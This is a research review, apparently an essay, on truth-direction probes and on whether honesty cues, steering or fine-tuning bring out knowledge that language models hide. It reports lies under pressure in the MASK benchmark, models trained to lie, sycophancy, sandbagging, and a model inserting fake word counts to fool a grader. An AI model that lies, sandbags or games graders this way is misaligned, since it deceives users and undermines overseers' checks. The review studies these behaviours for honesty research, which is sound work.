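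The probe itself is a list of weights, w, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a single number, written w·(h − μ). The function σ turns that number into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(w·(h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with averages of 3 and 1, and the probe's weights were 2 and −1. A statement with activations of 4 and 0 differs from those averages by 1 and −1. Its total is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, so p is 0.95. A statement with activations of 2 and 2 has a total of −3, so p is 0.05. Training adjusts the weights until true statements tend to get a high p and false ones a low p. The final weights are the truth direction, and researchers test them on statements they left out of training.

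Researchers compare the truth directions from different prompts or tasks in two ways. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite ways. In a transfer test, researchers apply a probe trained on one prompt or task to statements from another, without retraining it, and measure how well it ranks them, usually as an AUROC.

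These measures can disagree. For example, a model might have two activations that are both 1 for every true statement and both −1 for every false one. One probe uses only the first activation, with weights of 1 and 0, and another uses only the second, with weights of 0 and 1. Their cosine similarity is 0, yet both sort the statements perfectly because the two activations are always equal.

Real models have the same problem. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a Llama model with 8,192 activations per token, but their data varied along fewer than 100 directions. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets. A corrected version, which gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary, explained 98%. In the two-activation example, the corrected similarity would be 1.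 Orthogonal truth directions alone are therefore not good evidence that a model represents two separate kinds of truth.

By early 2023, several groups had trained probes, which are classifiers that use a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that some of these probes failed on statements containing the word "not", so the probes may have detected something that only accompanied truth in the training data. Later that year, Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* presented evidence that larger models have a more general truth direction, which works across topics and sentence structures.

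When truth probes fail on negated statements, the cause seems to lie partly in the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six in the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers also trained probes on a Llama model with random weights. Those probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained weights, so the latter were detecting something the model had learned.

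### A bare statement and a question about it

Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with questions on nine tasks. Three tasks used a simple fact, such as "The city of Paris is in France", a negated fact, or two facts joined by "and". Three involved counting the cities in a list that were in a given country, and three involved sums with one, two or three operations. The researchers trained a separate probe for each task, prompt and layer.

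For simple facts, the models' internal states distinguished true statements from false ones even without a question. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on bare statements was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. It may have been detecting whether the city and country belonged together, since a matching pair makes a sentence true without "not" and false with it. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

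For simple facts, adding "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:" to a statement gave a truth direction nearly orthogonal to the one for bare statements. For counting and arithmetic, the two directions also differed greatly in the early and middle layers but were more similar in the last layers. Differently worded questions gave closely matching directions.

The researchers also tested parts of the prompt separately, and these controls change how the result looks:

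| Text before the statement | Text after it | Similarity to the bare statement's truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | None | High |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Lower still, and near zero for simple facts |

The question alone hardly changed the direction, even though the model had processed it before reaching the statement. "Answer:" had a large effect even after a meaningless sentence. Replacing its colon with a full stop made almost no difference, so the punctuation was not responsible. Much of the shift therefore seems to come from the model reaching the point where it must reply, and the request to judge correctness adds to it.

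The question had one effect that the control sentences lacked, which was to help probes trained on one kind of statement transfer to another. At layer 25, a probe trained on bare one-step sums transferred well to simple facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but one trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly. When the prompts asked for a judgement, these scores rose to 1.0 and 0.96 respectively. The request seems to have made the model represent the truth of sums and the truth of facts more similarly. In the two Gemma models, though, transfer improved most clearly from counting to simple facts.

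No prompt made the probes work well on harder tasks. Probes trained on simple facts failed once the model had to count cities in a list of three or more. Even a probe trained on counting fell from an AUROC of about 1.0 on lists of two cities to 0.8 on longer ones. On lists of five, a probe trained on lists of two scored only 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. A probe trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. With the prompt "Is the following correct?", even a probe trained on three-step sums scored only 0.59 on that task.

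With the question, truth sometimes became readable at a later layer or reached a lower peak on these harder tasks. It might have become easier to read if the question had led the models to do more work before replying. The researchers used only linear probes on the last token, so the models could have held the answers in another form. They also tested only small models and did not let them reason in writing, as a model normally would for a long count.

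### Honesty cues and instructions to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, tested an honesty cue more directly and also recorded the models' answers. Every prompt asked for "True" or "False". The neutral version called the model an AI assistant. The truthful version called it honest and told it always to be truthful, and the deceptive version called it dishonest and told it to assess the statement incorrectly. The table gives the percentage of simple affirmative statements that each model judged correctly:

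| Model | Neutral | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.1% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2% | 99.5% | 60.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1% | 95.0% | 49.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 97.9% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 96.1% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0% | 93.6% | 59.8% |

The honesty cue had little room to improve these scores. But it also made little difference on a harder set of general claims, where Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 76.3% to 77.0%. Some other changes were larger. The cue raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on one set of facts from 88.6% to 94.5%, but lowered Gemma-2-2B's score on statements joined by "and" from 78.3% to 60.7%.

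The instruction to lie affected the models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave mostly wrong answers, scoring so far below 50% that they must usually be able to distinguish true statements from false ones. Mistral-7B still gave mostly correct answers. Gemma-2-2B scored close to 50% on almost every task, which would happen if it gave the same reply regardless of the statement.

Long and colleagues examined the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. In Llama, the truthful and neutral prompts produced similar average features at every layer, with cosine similarity above 0.95 and more than 80% of active features shared. The deceptive prompt produced a much larger shift, mainly between layers 10 and 16.

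This fits the results from Poulis and colleagues, because the neutral prompt already asks for a judgement of truth. Turning a bare statement into a question changes the activations a good deal, but also calling the model honest adds little. Asking "True" or "False" may already direct the model toward the correct answer, which would explain why the honesty cue has little effect.

The larger shift under deceptive instructions is harder to interpret because the prompt contained words such as "dishonest", gave the model a different role and called for the opposite answer. Any of these could have changed the features. The Llama autoencoder also came from a version of the model without instruction training, so its features may not fit the tested version perfectly.

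Long and colleagues also trained probes to predict the answer each prompt called for, and these worked well under all three prompts. They concluded that a single boundary in the middle layers works for every prompt, and that lying happens when later layers produce the opposite word. But they trained separate probes for each prompt, so the results do not establish a single boundary. Under the deceptive prompt, the expected answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the answer also predicts the truth when reversed. Truth was therefore still readable, but the probe could have been detecting the planned lie.

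### Other text and other kinds of truth

Text other than accuracy instructions can also move a truth direction. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed a premise before each statement. One prompt described a picture of four children playing in water, then gave the statement "The children are wet." With school science questions and Llama-2-7B, one probe gave statements an average probability of 0.50 with no premise, 0.92 when the premises supported the statement, and 0.10 when they contradicted it.

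For probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often changed the result about as much as the real premise did. Training the probes with premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text to roughly 40 to 80% of the real premise's effect. Experiments on accuracy cues therefore need a control sentence of similar length.

In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma found that relevant context usually changed truth directions more than random context did, though they compared the two only in the final layer. Adding context also generally moved true and false statements further apart.

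Schouten and colleagues found that instruction training made the later layers of OLMo-7B respond more strongly to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. The researchers suggest that instruction-trained models tend to represent what the prompt asserts as true, even when it conflicts with their own assessment. This could help explain why chatbots elaborated on invented details in medical notes until they were warned that the notes might be wrong.

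Truth directions also depend on the kind of truth. Ying and colleagues used statements that were true by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the other four.

The same probes did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on two kinds of dishonesty. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because a user who gave that instruction would expect false ones.

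With those reversed labels, a probe that still detected plain truth would have scored close to 0, and one that detected whether the model was following its assigned role would have scored close to 1. A score near 0.5 means the probe detected neither very well. One sentence of instruction had changed the activations enough to make the probe unreliable. But the activations still contained the information, since a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one.

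Some of the separation comes from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest this difference may be connected to why chat models are more sycophantic.

### When the true answer is also the expected answer

A probe can score perfectly without detecting what its name suggests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and then a speaker claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

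On ally trials, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so labeling the examples by either one produces the same training data. A probe trained only on these trials may detect either, and testing it on more ally trials cannot show which.

On rival trials the labels are opposites, which ties the two scores together. AUROC is the share of comparisons that trials labelled 1 win against trials labelled 0, with a tie counting as half. Reversing every label turns each win into a loss and leaves the ties as they were. Therefore:

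AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Suppose a probe scores two rival trials with a true value of 1 at 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a true value of 0 at 0.3 and 0.6. There are four ways to pair a trial of each kind, and the trial with a true value of 1 scores higher in only one of them (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The expected answer has the opposite value on each of these trials, so the same scores rank the other three pairs correctly, and the AUROC for the expected answer is 0.75.

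A very low score for truth can therefore mean that the probe detects the expected answer very well. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still perfectly readable from them. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth.

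The comparison is limited because the better probe had about twice as many training examples and needed labelled examples of lying, which researchers may not have for a model they only suspect of lying. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have found a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tested a version in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, the value was unreadable up to layer 16 but perfectly readable by layer 24, which makes simple copying unlikely.

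A probe trained on ally trials does not always follow the expected answer. Jayabahu also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B models that came to give rivals the same answer whatever the true value. In these models, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. The training labels were consistent with a probe that tracked either the truth or the expected answer.

Training a new probe for every prompt can also make it look as if some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to lie to rivals, and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each wording. These refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 for truth on rival trials. Jayabahu also trained a probe on one wording, froze its weights, and tested it on the other 14, where it scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe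 scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified the ally trials perfectly.

However, freezing a probe is not always better. Frozen probes trained in the game with a stated value fell as low as 0.282 when the model had to work the value out, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether the information is still readable in the same way, so it can fail even when a refitted probe shows that the information is readable.

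Probes can also track a model's judgement of its answers. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about maths and films, then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. Lu focused on cases where the model confidently rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one. Lu trained probes on the correctness of answers in one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight comparisons, the probes ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected.

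Whether a probe detects the truth or the model's opinion of it matters less for studying latent knowledge than for checking facts, since a cue can only bring out knowledge the model already has. But researchers cannot tell which of the two a probe detects when the model judges nearly every test item correctly.

### What a shifted truth direction shows

Poulis and colleagues found the near-orthogonal directions by training separate probes, some on bare statements and others on the same statements with a question. For simple facts, both kinds of probe worked well, so the question neither supplied nor removed the information. The angle between the directions is less informative, because training may have settled on different patterns that would both have worked, as in the example with two activations.

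The researchers got firmer evidence that the activations changed by applying frozen probes, trained on bare statements, to the versions with a question. Performance dropped sharply for plain and negated facts at some layers, and was much lower for counting at every layer. It fell less for arithmetic. Because the probes' weights were fixed, the drops must come from changes in the activations. The extra words must have done more than shift every statement's score by the same amount, because that would leave the ranking unchanged.

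The improved transfer from arithmetic to facts raises the problem of labels again, because the correct reply to "Is the following correct?" is "yes" for every true statement and "no" for every false one. A probe trained on sums could be detecting that the model is about to agree, and that signal could work just as well for statements about cities. This would also help explain why "Answer:" matters so much and why different questions give similar directions.

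The probes were probably not detecting the word "yes" itself, because one of the questions asked for TRUE or FALSE. Another question, "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?", is weak evidence against the broader idea that the probes were detecting the model's answer. Taken literally, the question has the same answer for true and false statements, yet it produced a similar truth direction. But the models may have treated it as a request to judge the statement, and the researchers did not analyse their answers.

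Asking "Is the following incorrect?" would be a better test, because the correct answer for true statements would then be "no". Researchers could train a probe on the original question and apply it without retraining to the new one. If true statements still scored higher than false ones, the probe would be detecting truth, whereas a reversed ranking would mean it was detecting the expected answer.

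A shift in the truth direction fits all three explanations of a cue's effect. The models represented simple facts correctly without a question, so they had knowledge that a cue could bring out, but the shift does not show that the cue made them use it. Extra work could also change the activations, although the failures on counting and longer sums give no sign of it. A new role or answer format can change the activations too, as the instruction to pretend to be dishonest did. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to connect the shift to better answers.

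### Information that a model may not use

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but later layers may not use it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its output changes.

When Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of a premise towards "false" in Llama-2-13B, the model represented statements that followed from the premise as less likely to be true, by up to about 10 percentage points, and statements that contradicted it as more likely to be true. This suggests that the model uses information along the truth direction to relate statements to each other. But they measured the effect with a probe along the same direction, so the experiment does not show that the model's answers would change.

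Ying and colleagues moved the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along various truth directions and measured how this changed the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer probability by about 5% on average. Most of this gain came on questions where the model already favoured the right answer, so these directions mainly made it more confident. The general direction, which could detect truth across all the datasets, lowered the ratio by about 7%.

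Jayabahu found a similar mismatch. In the Gemma model that had learned to lie to rivals, one direction in the activations detected truth perfectly, but pushing the activations along it produced at most 2 truthful answers out of 1,000. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, Jayabahu compared this direction with the one from ally trials. On rival trials with a true value of 1, the direction from ally trials could move the rate of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while the other direction, which detected truth better, moved it only between 37% and 52%.

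The models may still have used information about the truth despite these weak effects. Jayabahu also tried to remove this information from the activations by deleting a single truth direction, and the model's answers barely changed. But a newly trained probe could still recover the true value perfectly, so the removal had failed and the model could have been using the information that remained.

Replacing a whole list of activations has a much stronger effect. Jayabahu copied activations from ally trials into rival trials in the middle layers of a Llama-3.1-8B model that had learned to lie, and this reversed its answer at least 99% of the time. Later layers must use something in those activations, but the copied list includes the speaker's role as well as the secret value. Researchers could test an accuracy cue the same way, by copying activations from a prompt with the cue into one without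 it and checking whether more answers become correct. Neither Poulis and colleagues nor Long and colleagues ran this test.

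## When a model knows the truth but says otherwise, does asking for honesty bring it out?

Telling a model to be honest makes it contradict what it knows somewhat less often, but it usually still gives many false answers. In one censored model, an instruction to be accurate recovered almost no additional facts, while training on unrelated examples of honesty raised the share recovered from about 26% to 73%. Experiments like these directly test whether a cue reveals knowledge, because the researchers first check what the model can answer when nothing pushes it towards a false answer.

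### Separating lies from mistakes

A model that states a falsehood may be lying or mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing what a model writes under pressure with its answer to a plain question.

Each of the 1,500 test cases starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A prompt written by a person then gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, such as in a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers also ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. They treat the neutral answers as the model's belief if those answers are consistent.

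Another language model reads each response and identifies which answer, if any, the response commits to. A program then compares the results. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the case counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is true. A model that states a false belief it holds is honest but inaccurate. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

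The prompts never include a claim that there is new evidence, because this could change the model's belief as well as its statement. They also contain no obvious fiction or matters of opinion.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). After GPT-4o answered, Ren and colleagues also released it from the role it had been playing and asked about its previous response. In 83.6% of the clear cases, its replies matched the benchmark's verdict on whether it had lied.

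These are all old models, and newer ones can do much better. *Smarter models lie less* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning on, avoided lying in 95% of cases. But according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, scores have been reported for only a few of the models released since the original study, so the benchmark offers little evidence about the strongest current models.

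A case without a lie is not always a case of honesty, because MASK also counts evasions, refusals and cases where the model has no consistent belief. *Smarter models lie less* objects to this scoring, and an invented example shows why it matters here. Suppose two cues each prevent 10 lies in 100 cases:

| | States its belief | Lies | Evades or has no belief | MASK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
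| Cue A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Cue B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 70 |

Two cues could get the same score even if Cue A brings out knowledge and Cue B only makes the model more evasive. Real models' scores could easily hide this difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model in the main comparison openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases, so Claude must have evaded, refused or lacked a belief in at least 27%.

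### An honesty cue against pressure to lie

Ren and colleagues tested an honesty cue on two small, already old models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. They added an instruction to be "honest and truthful" before each case's own instructions. This raised the smaller model's score by 12.2 percentage points and the larger one's by 8.8.

They also tried changing the activations without adding any instruction to the prompt. First they ran the models on the same text with an honest and a dishonest instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. If v is this difference and h is the model's ordinary activations at a later layer, the target is:

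h + αv

Here α controls the size of the change. The researchers then trained a small set of extra weights to bring the activations close to the target. Scores rose by 6.6 points for the 7B model and 13.1 for the 13B model, so neither method was consistently better.

Extra work probably doesn't explain these gains, because the models had already given the answer when asked plainly. Revelation and performance are harder to separate. The researchers measured both methods by the share of cases without a lie, so some or all of the improvement could come from evasion. The cue also competed with other instructions, and its success may depend on which instruction a model tends to follow. The change to the activations is similarly ambiguous, because v contains every difference between an honest and a dishonest role, including style.

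Later work on activations has achieved more. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes a method that intervenes only on tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a learned boundary. The method raised a model's honesty rate on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%.

Ren and colleagues also compared how much models lied with how strongly they preferred honesty. They calculated that preference from the models' choices between outcomes, such as admitting a costly mistake at work or falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less, with a correlation of about −0.5 across all the cases. If a model lies because its training gave other goals more weight, an honesty cue may have a weaker preference to draw on than an accuracy prompt has in people who already care about accuracy.

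### Models that researchers trained to lie

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic compared honesty cues with further training in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (November 2025). They used five settings, three of which involved models that researchers had trained to lie. The models answered honestly 27% of the time on average across the five settings.

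The most effective single method was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples used here showed a model responding honestly even when its instructions encouraged deception. None covered the subjects the test models lied about, yet fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate to 52%. Combining fine-tuning with an honesty prompt raised the rate to 65%.

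Since the training examples did not contain the hidden information, much of it must have been in the models already. The last 13 points are evidence that a cue can still help after training has made a model more inclined to be honest. Even with both methods, the models answered dishonestly about a third of the time.

The team also tried to give the model a separate part of its response where it would always be honest, even if the rest was not. This worked no better than training the model to be honest in general and then asking it to fill in that part. The model lied in that part about the same things it lied about elsewhere.

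### What censored models know

Models deliberately trained to lie may not behave like models that became dishonest during ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies models from Chinese developers, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The same models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have at least some of the information.

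The researchers wrote 90 test questions on 12 censored subjects and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1 mini, which is not censored in this way. Another model checked the facts. They then generated ten answers to each question from Qwen3-32B and from a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. A fact counts as recovered if the ten answers state it correctly more often than they contradict it:

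| Method | 32B: recovered | 32B: contradicted | 8B: recovered | 8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instruction | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Truthful answers to other questions | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Change to activations | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |

For each model, the researchers chose the instruction that worked best out of five on a separate set of ten questions. The larger model received an honesty cue that began "Be completely honest. Never lie, mislead, or withhold factual information." It gained 7 points, which could be chance, because the gain is only about one and a half times the statistical error of the comparison if the two sets of answers are independent. The smaller model's instruction was to be a neutral encyclopedia, which is closer to an accuracy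 prompt combined with a role than to an honesty cue.

That instruction changed the smaller model's behaviour without bringing out new facts. The share of its answers containing a falsehood fell from 45.4% to 36.2%, mostly because refusals doubled from 17.6% to 35.4%. If these percentages cover all responses, the share of non-refusals containing a falsehood barely changed, from about 55% to about 56%. A typical answer mentioned slightly more of the facts (17.3%, up from 14.1%), but the ten answers together recovered almost exactly as many as before.

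Fine-tuning had a very different effect on the same model. The training examples came from conversations in which a model had been dishonest and then answered a follow-up question about it honestly. They did not cover the censored subjects, so they could not have taught the model the missing facts. Nearly half of the facts became accessible after this training, so the model already had them even though the instruction had failed to bring them out. A cue that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

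It is less clear that the training worked by teaching honesty. Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat examples not designed to teach honesty, also made the models more truthful. That benefit disappeared when the researchers kept Alpaca's questions but replaced the answers with ones from DeepSeek, a censored Chinese model, so further training alone doesn't seem to weaken the habit of censorship. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have led the models to adopt different values.

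Examples in the prompt raise the same problem. The researchers placed 16 TruthfulQA questions before the censored question, along with truthful answers the model itself had given earlier. This worked well, including on much larger models. In DeepSeek-R1, it raised the share of recovered facts from 26.1% to 92.0%. Yet random chat examples unrelated to truthfulness produced most of the improvement in Qwen3-32B. Casademunt and colleagues think a long conversation may disrupt the model's tendency to refuse. Several other techniques that work around refusals also recovered more facts than the instruction did, without asking for honesty.

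The facts that came out were still part of the model's knowledge, but these controls make it doubtful that the emphasis on honesty brought them out.

More reasoning did not help much either. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised the share of facts recovered from 68.8% to 74.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of answers containing a falsehood stayed at 36.6%. Reasoning can help a model recall an obscure fact, but recall does not seem to have been the main difficulty here.

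### Judging an answer and confessing to it

Casademunt and colleagues also had the censored models assess their own false answers in two ways. In one, they presented the answer as another model's and asked the censored model to judge its accuracy. In the other, they continued the conversation and asked the model whether its last response contained any inaccurate or biased statements.

The table shows how often each model flagged untruthful and truthful answers as wrong. The last column gives d′ for these rates:

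| Model and question | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, as another model's answer | 80.9% | 8.3% | 2.26 |
| 32B, as its own | 77.6% | 27.0% | 1.37 |
| 8B, as another model's answer | 95.5% | 29.0% | 2.25 |
| 8B, as its own | 20.5% | 51.6% | −0.86 |

When Qwen3-32B judged the answers as another model's, it did almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. So it could usually recognise a false statement it had just produced. This is good evidence of latent knowledge, obtained without an honesty cue.

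The larger model confessed to far more mistakes it had not made, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Reluctance to admit mistakes can't alone explain these results, because it would make a model flag fewer answers of both kinds, raising its criterion and leaving d′ about the same. The wording may be partly responsible. The question asked about "biased" statements as well as inaccurate ones, and a censored model may classify an answer that departs from the official account as biased. The two methods differed in wording, context and whose answer was being judged, so the table can't show how much each difference mattered.

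Wang and colleagues also got good results by asking models to classify their own statements, with an AUROC of 0.82. Using an honesty-trained model as the judge raised this only to 0.88. Anthropic has since reported that models trained to detect lies barely beat prompted models on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and that larger prompted models often did better.

Asking for a judgement of an answer can therefore be a more useful way to check whether it is true than asking the original model to be honest. However, the judge can only catch falsehoods that contradict what it knows, and an answer that leaves out an important fact may contain no falsehoods.

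### Training a model to confess

Developers can make confessions more reliable by training for them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a second output, called a confession, when asked for one after its main answer. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method.

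During training, a separate grader rewarded the confession for honesty alone. This did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated. In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without keeping to those lengths, which could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, it admitted that it had missed the required lengths.

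Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, not just those in which it misbehaved. If a model misbehaved a fifth of the time, this rate would mean it failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

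Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might learn to be honest even with an imperfect grader. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Cheating is then five times as likely to earn the reward. In the confession, the model might still have a 50% chance of getting away with a lie. But it can easily point to where it cheated, and a grader can easily check this. If an honest confession earns the reward more than half the time, the model does better by confessing honestly than by lying.

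OpenAI tested this with a weak grader that could not count words well and that scored both the model's main answers and its confessions. As training went on, the model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, but its confessions grew more accurate, until it confessed to nearly all of its failures.

A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* expects the method to stop working as models become more capable. A model that could predict which false statements its grader would accept might write "this is fine", and checking that claim would be as hard as checking the original work. Barak and colleagues' argument depends on it being easier to verify an honest confession than to pass off a lie, so it gives little assurance in this case.

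### More honest or more thorough?

Samuel Marks, whose group at Anthropic produced the research by Wang and colleagues, doubted that the confession training had made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training. The tests encouraged the model to misbehave in its main answer, but as far as Marks could tell, they gave it no particular reason to hide the misbehavior afterwards. He thought the training might have made the confessions more thorough.

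Boaz Barak and Gabriel Wu of OpenAI accepted part of this argument. Barak agreed that the tests were not meant to provoke dishonest confessions. Wu examined the cases where the untrained model failed to confess and found no deliberate omissions, so the training had no deliberate dishonesty to remove in those tests.

Marks also thought the model might have learned to please its grader. He withdrew the suggestion after Wu and Barak pointed out that the final tests used a different grading question from the one in training. Wu still thought a weaker version was possible, because the training seemed to reward long confessions, and a long confession contains more sentences that a second grader could read as an admission. False confessions had become slightly more common on some tests.

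Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the training mainly made it more likely to state outright that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. The training made relatively little difference when the model had not misbehaved. If the model had only become readier to admit failure, false confessions should have risen along with true ones, so the training probably also made it better at telling whether it had misbehaved.

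In one test, by contrast, more of the model's confessions seemed to fall short after training. The model was told that developers would not release it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that in most of these cases the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say why, and they regard these cases as borderline. Still, a motive is what a dishonest confession would leave out, and it is harder to verify than a wrong answer.

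Marks pointed to another result that favours his view. Li and colleagues had trained a model to lie half the time in its first reply and always to say honestly in its second whether it had lied. When they trained only the honest reports and not the lying, the training had almost no effect on later tests, because the model was already reporting honestly. Marks concluded that honesty training helps only if it includes situations where the model would otherwise be dishonest.

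Wu replied that trying harder to find the right answer is, for most purposes, close to being more honest. That is reasonable for a company that wants to know when its model has cheated, but less satisfactory for deciding whether a cue reveals what the model already knew. A confession requires the model to compare its answer with each of its instructions, which could turn up mistakes it had not detected before. On the present evidence, this extra work explains the improvement at least as well as greater honesty does.

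The word-counting experiment could help decide between them, because the model cheated on its own initiative, but the experiment lacks a comparison with a model that went through the same training without the confessions. Barak expected that such a model's confessions would not have become more accurate, while Marks thought they might have improved anyway as the model learned how to cheat.

### Did the model ever believe the truth?

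An experiment on hidden knowledge assumes that the model knows the truth. Researchers often train a test model to make false statements and then treat each statement as a lie. But as *Did you lie?* explains, a model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue, may have come to believe that it is green, or may produce the words as a reflex. All three models would give the same answer, but an honesty cue could bring out the truth only in the first and perhaps the third.

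In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving examined seven families of publicly available models that researchers had trained in this way. For most families, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. The models' creators had usually checked that they behaved as intended, and most had built them to test general auditing methods, which do not necessarily require a hidden belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving then built 13 new models and used the models' written reasoning to verify that they believed the opposite of what they said.

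This makes failures to detect or correct lies especially hard to interpret. If an honesty cue has no effect on a model that says the sky is green, the cue may be weak or the model may hold no other answer. Success is easier to interpret when the correct answer is hard to guess. If a question has only two possible answers, a model can get the right one just by switching. The censored models had to produce specific names, dates and events, which they could hardly have done without having learned them.

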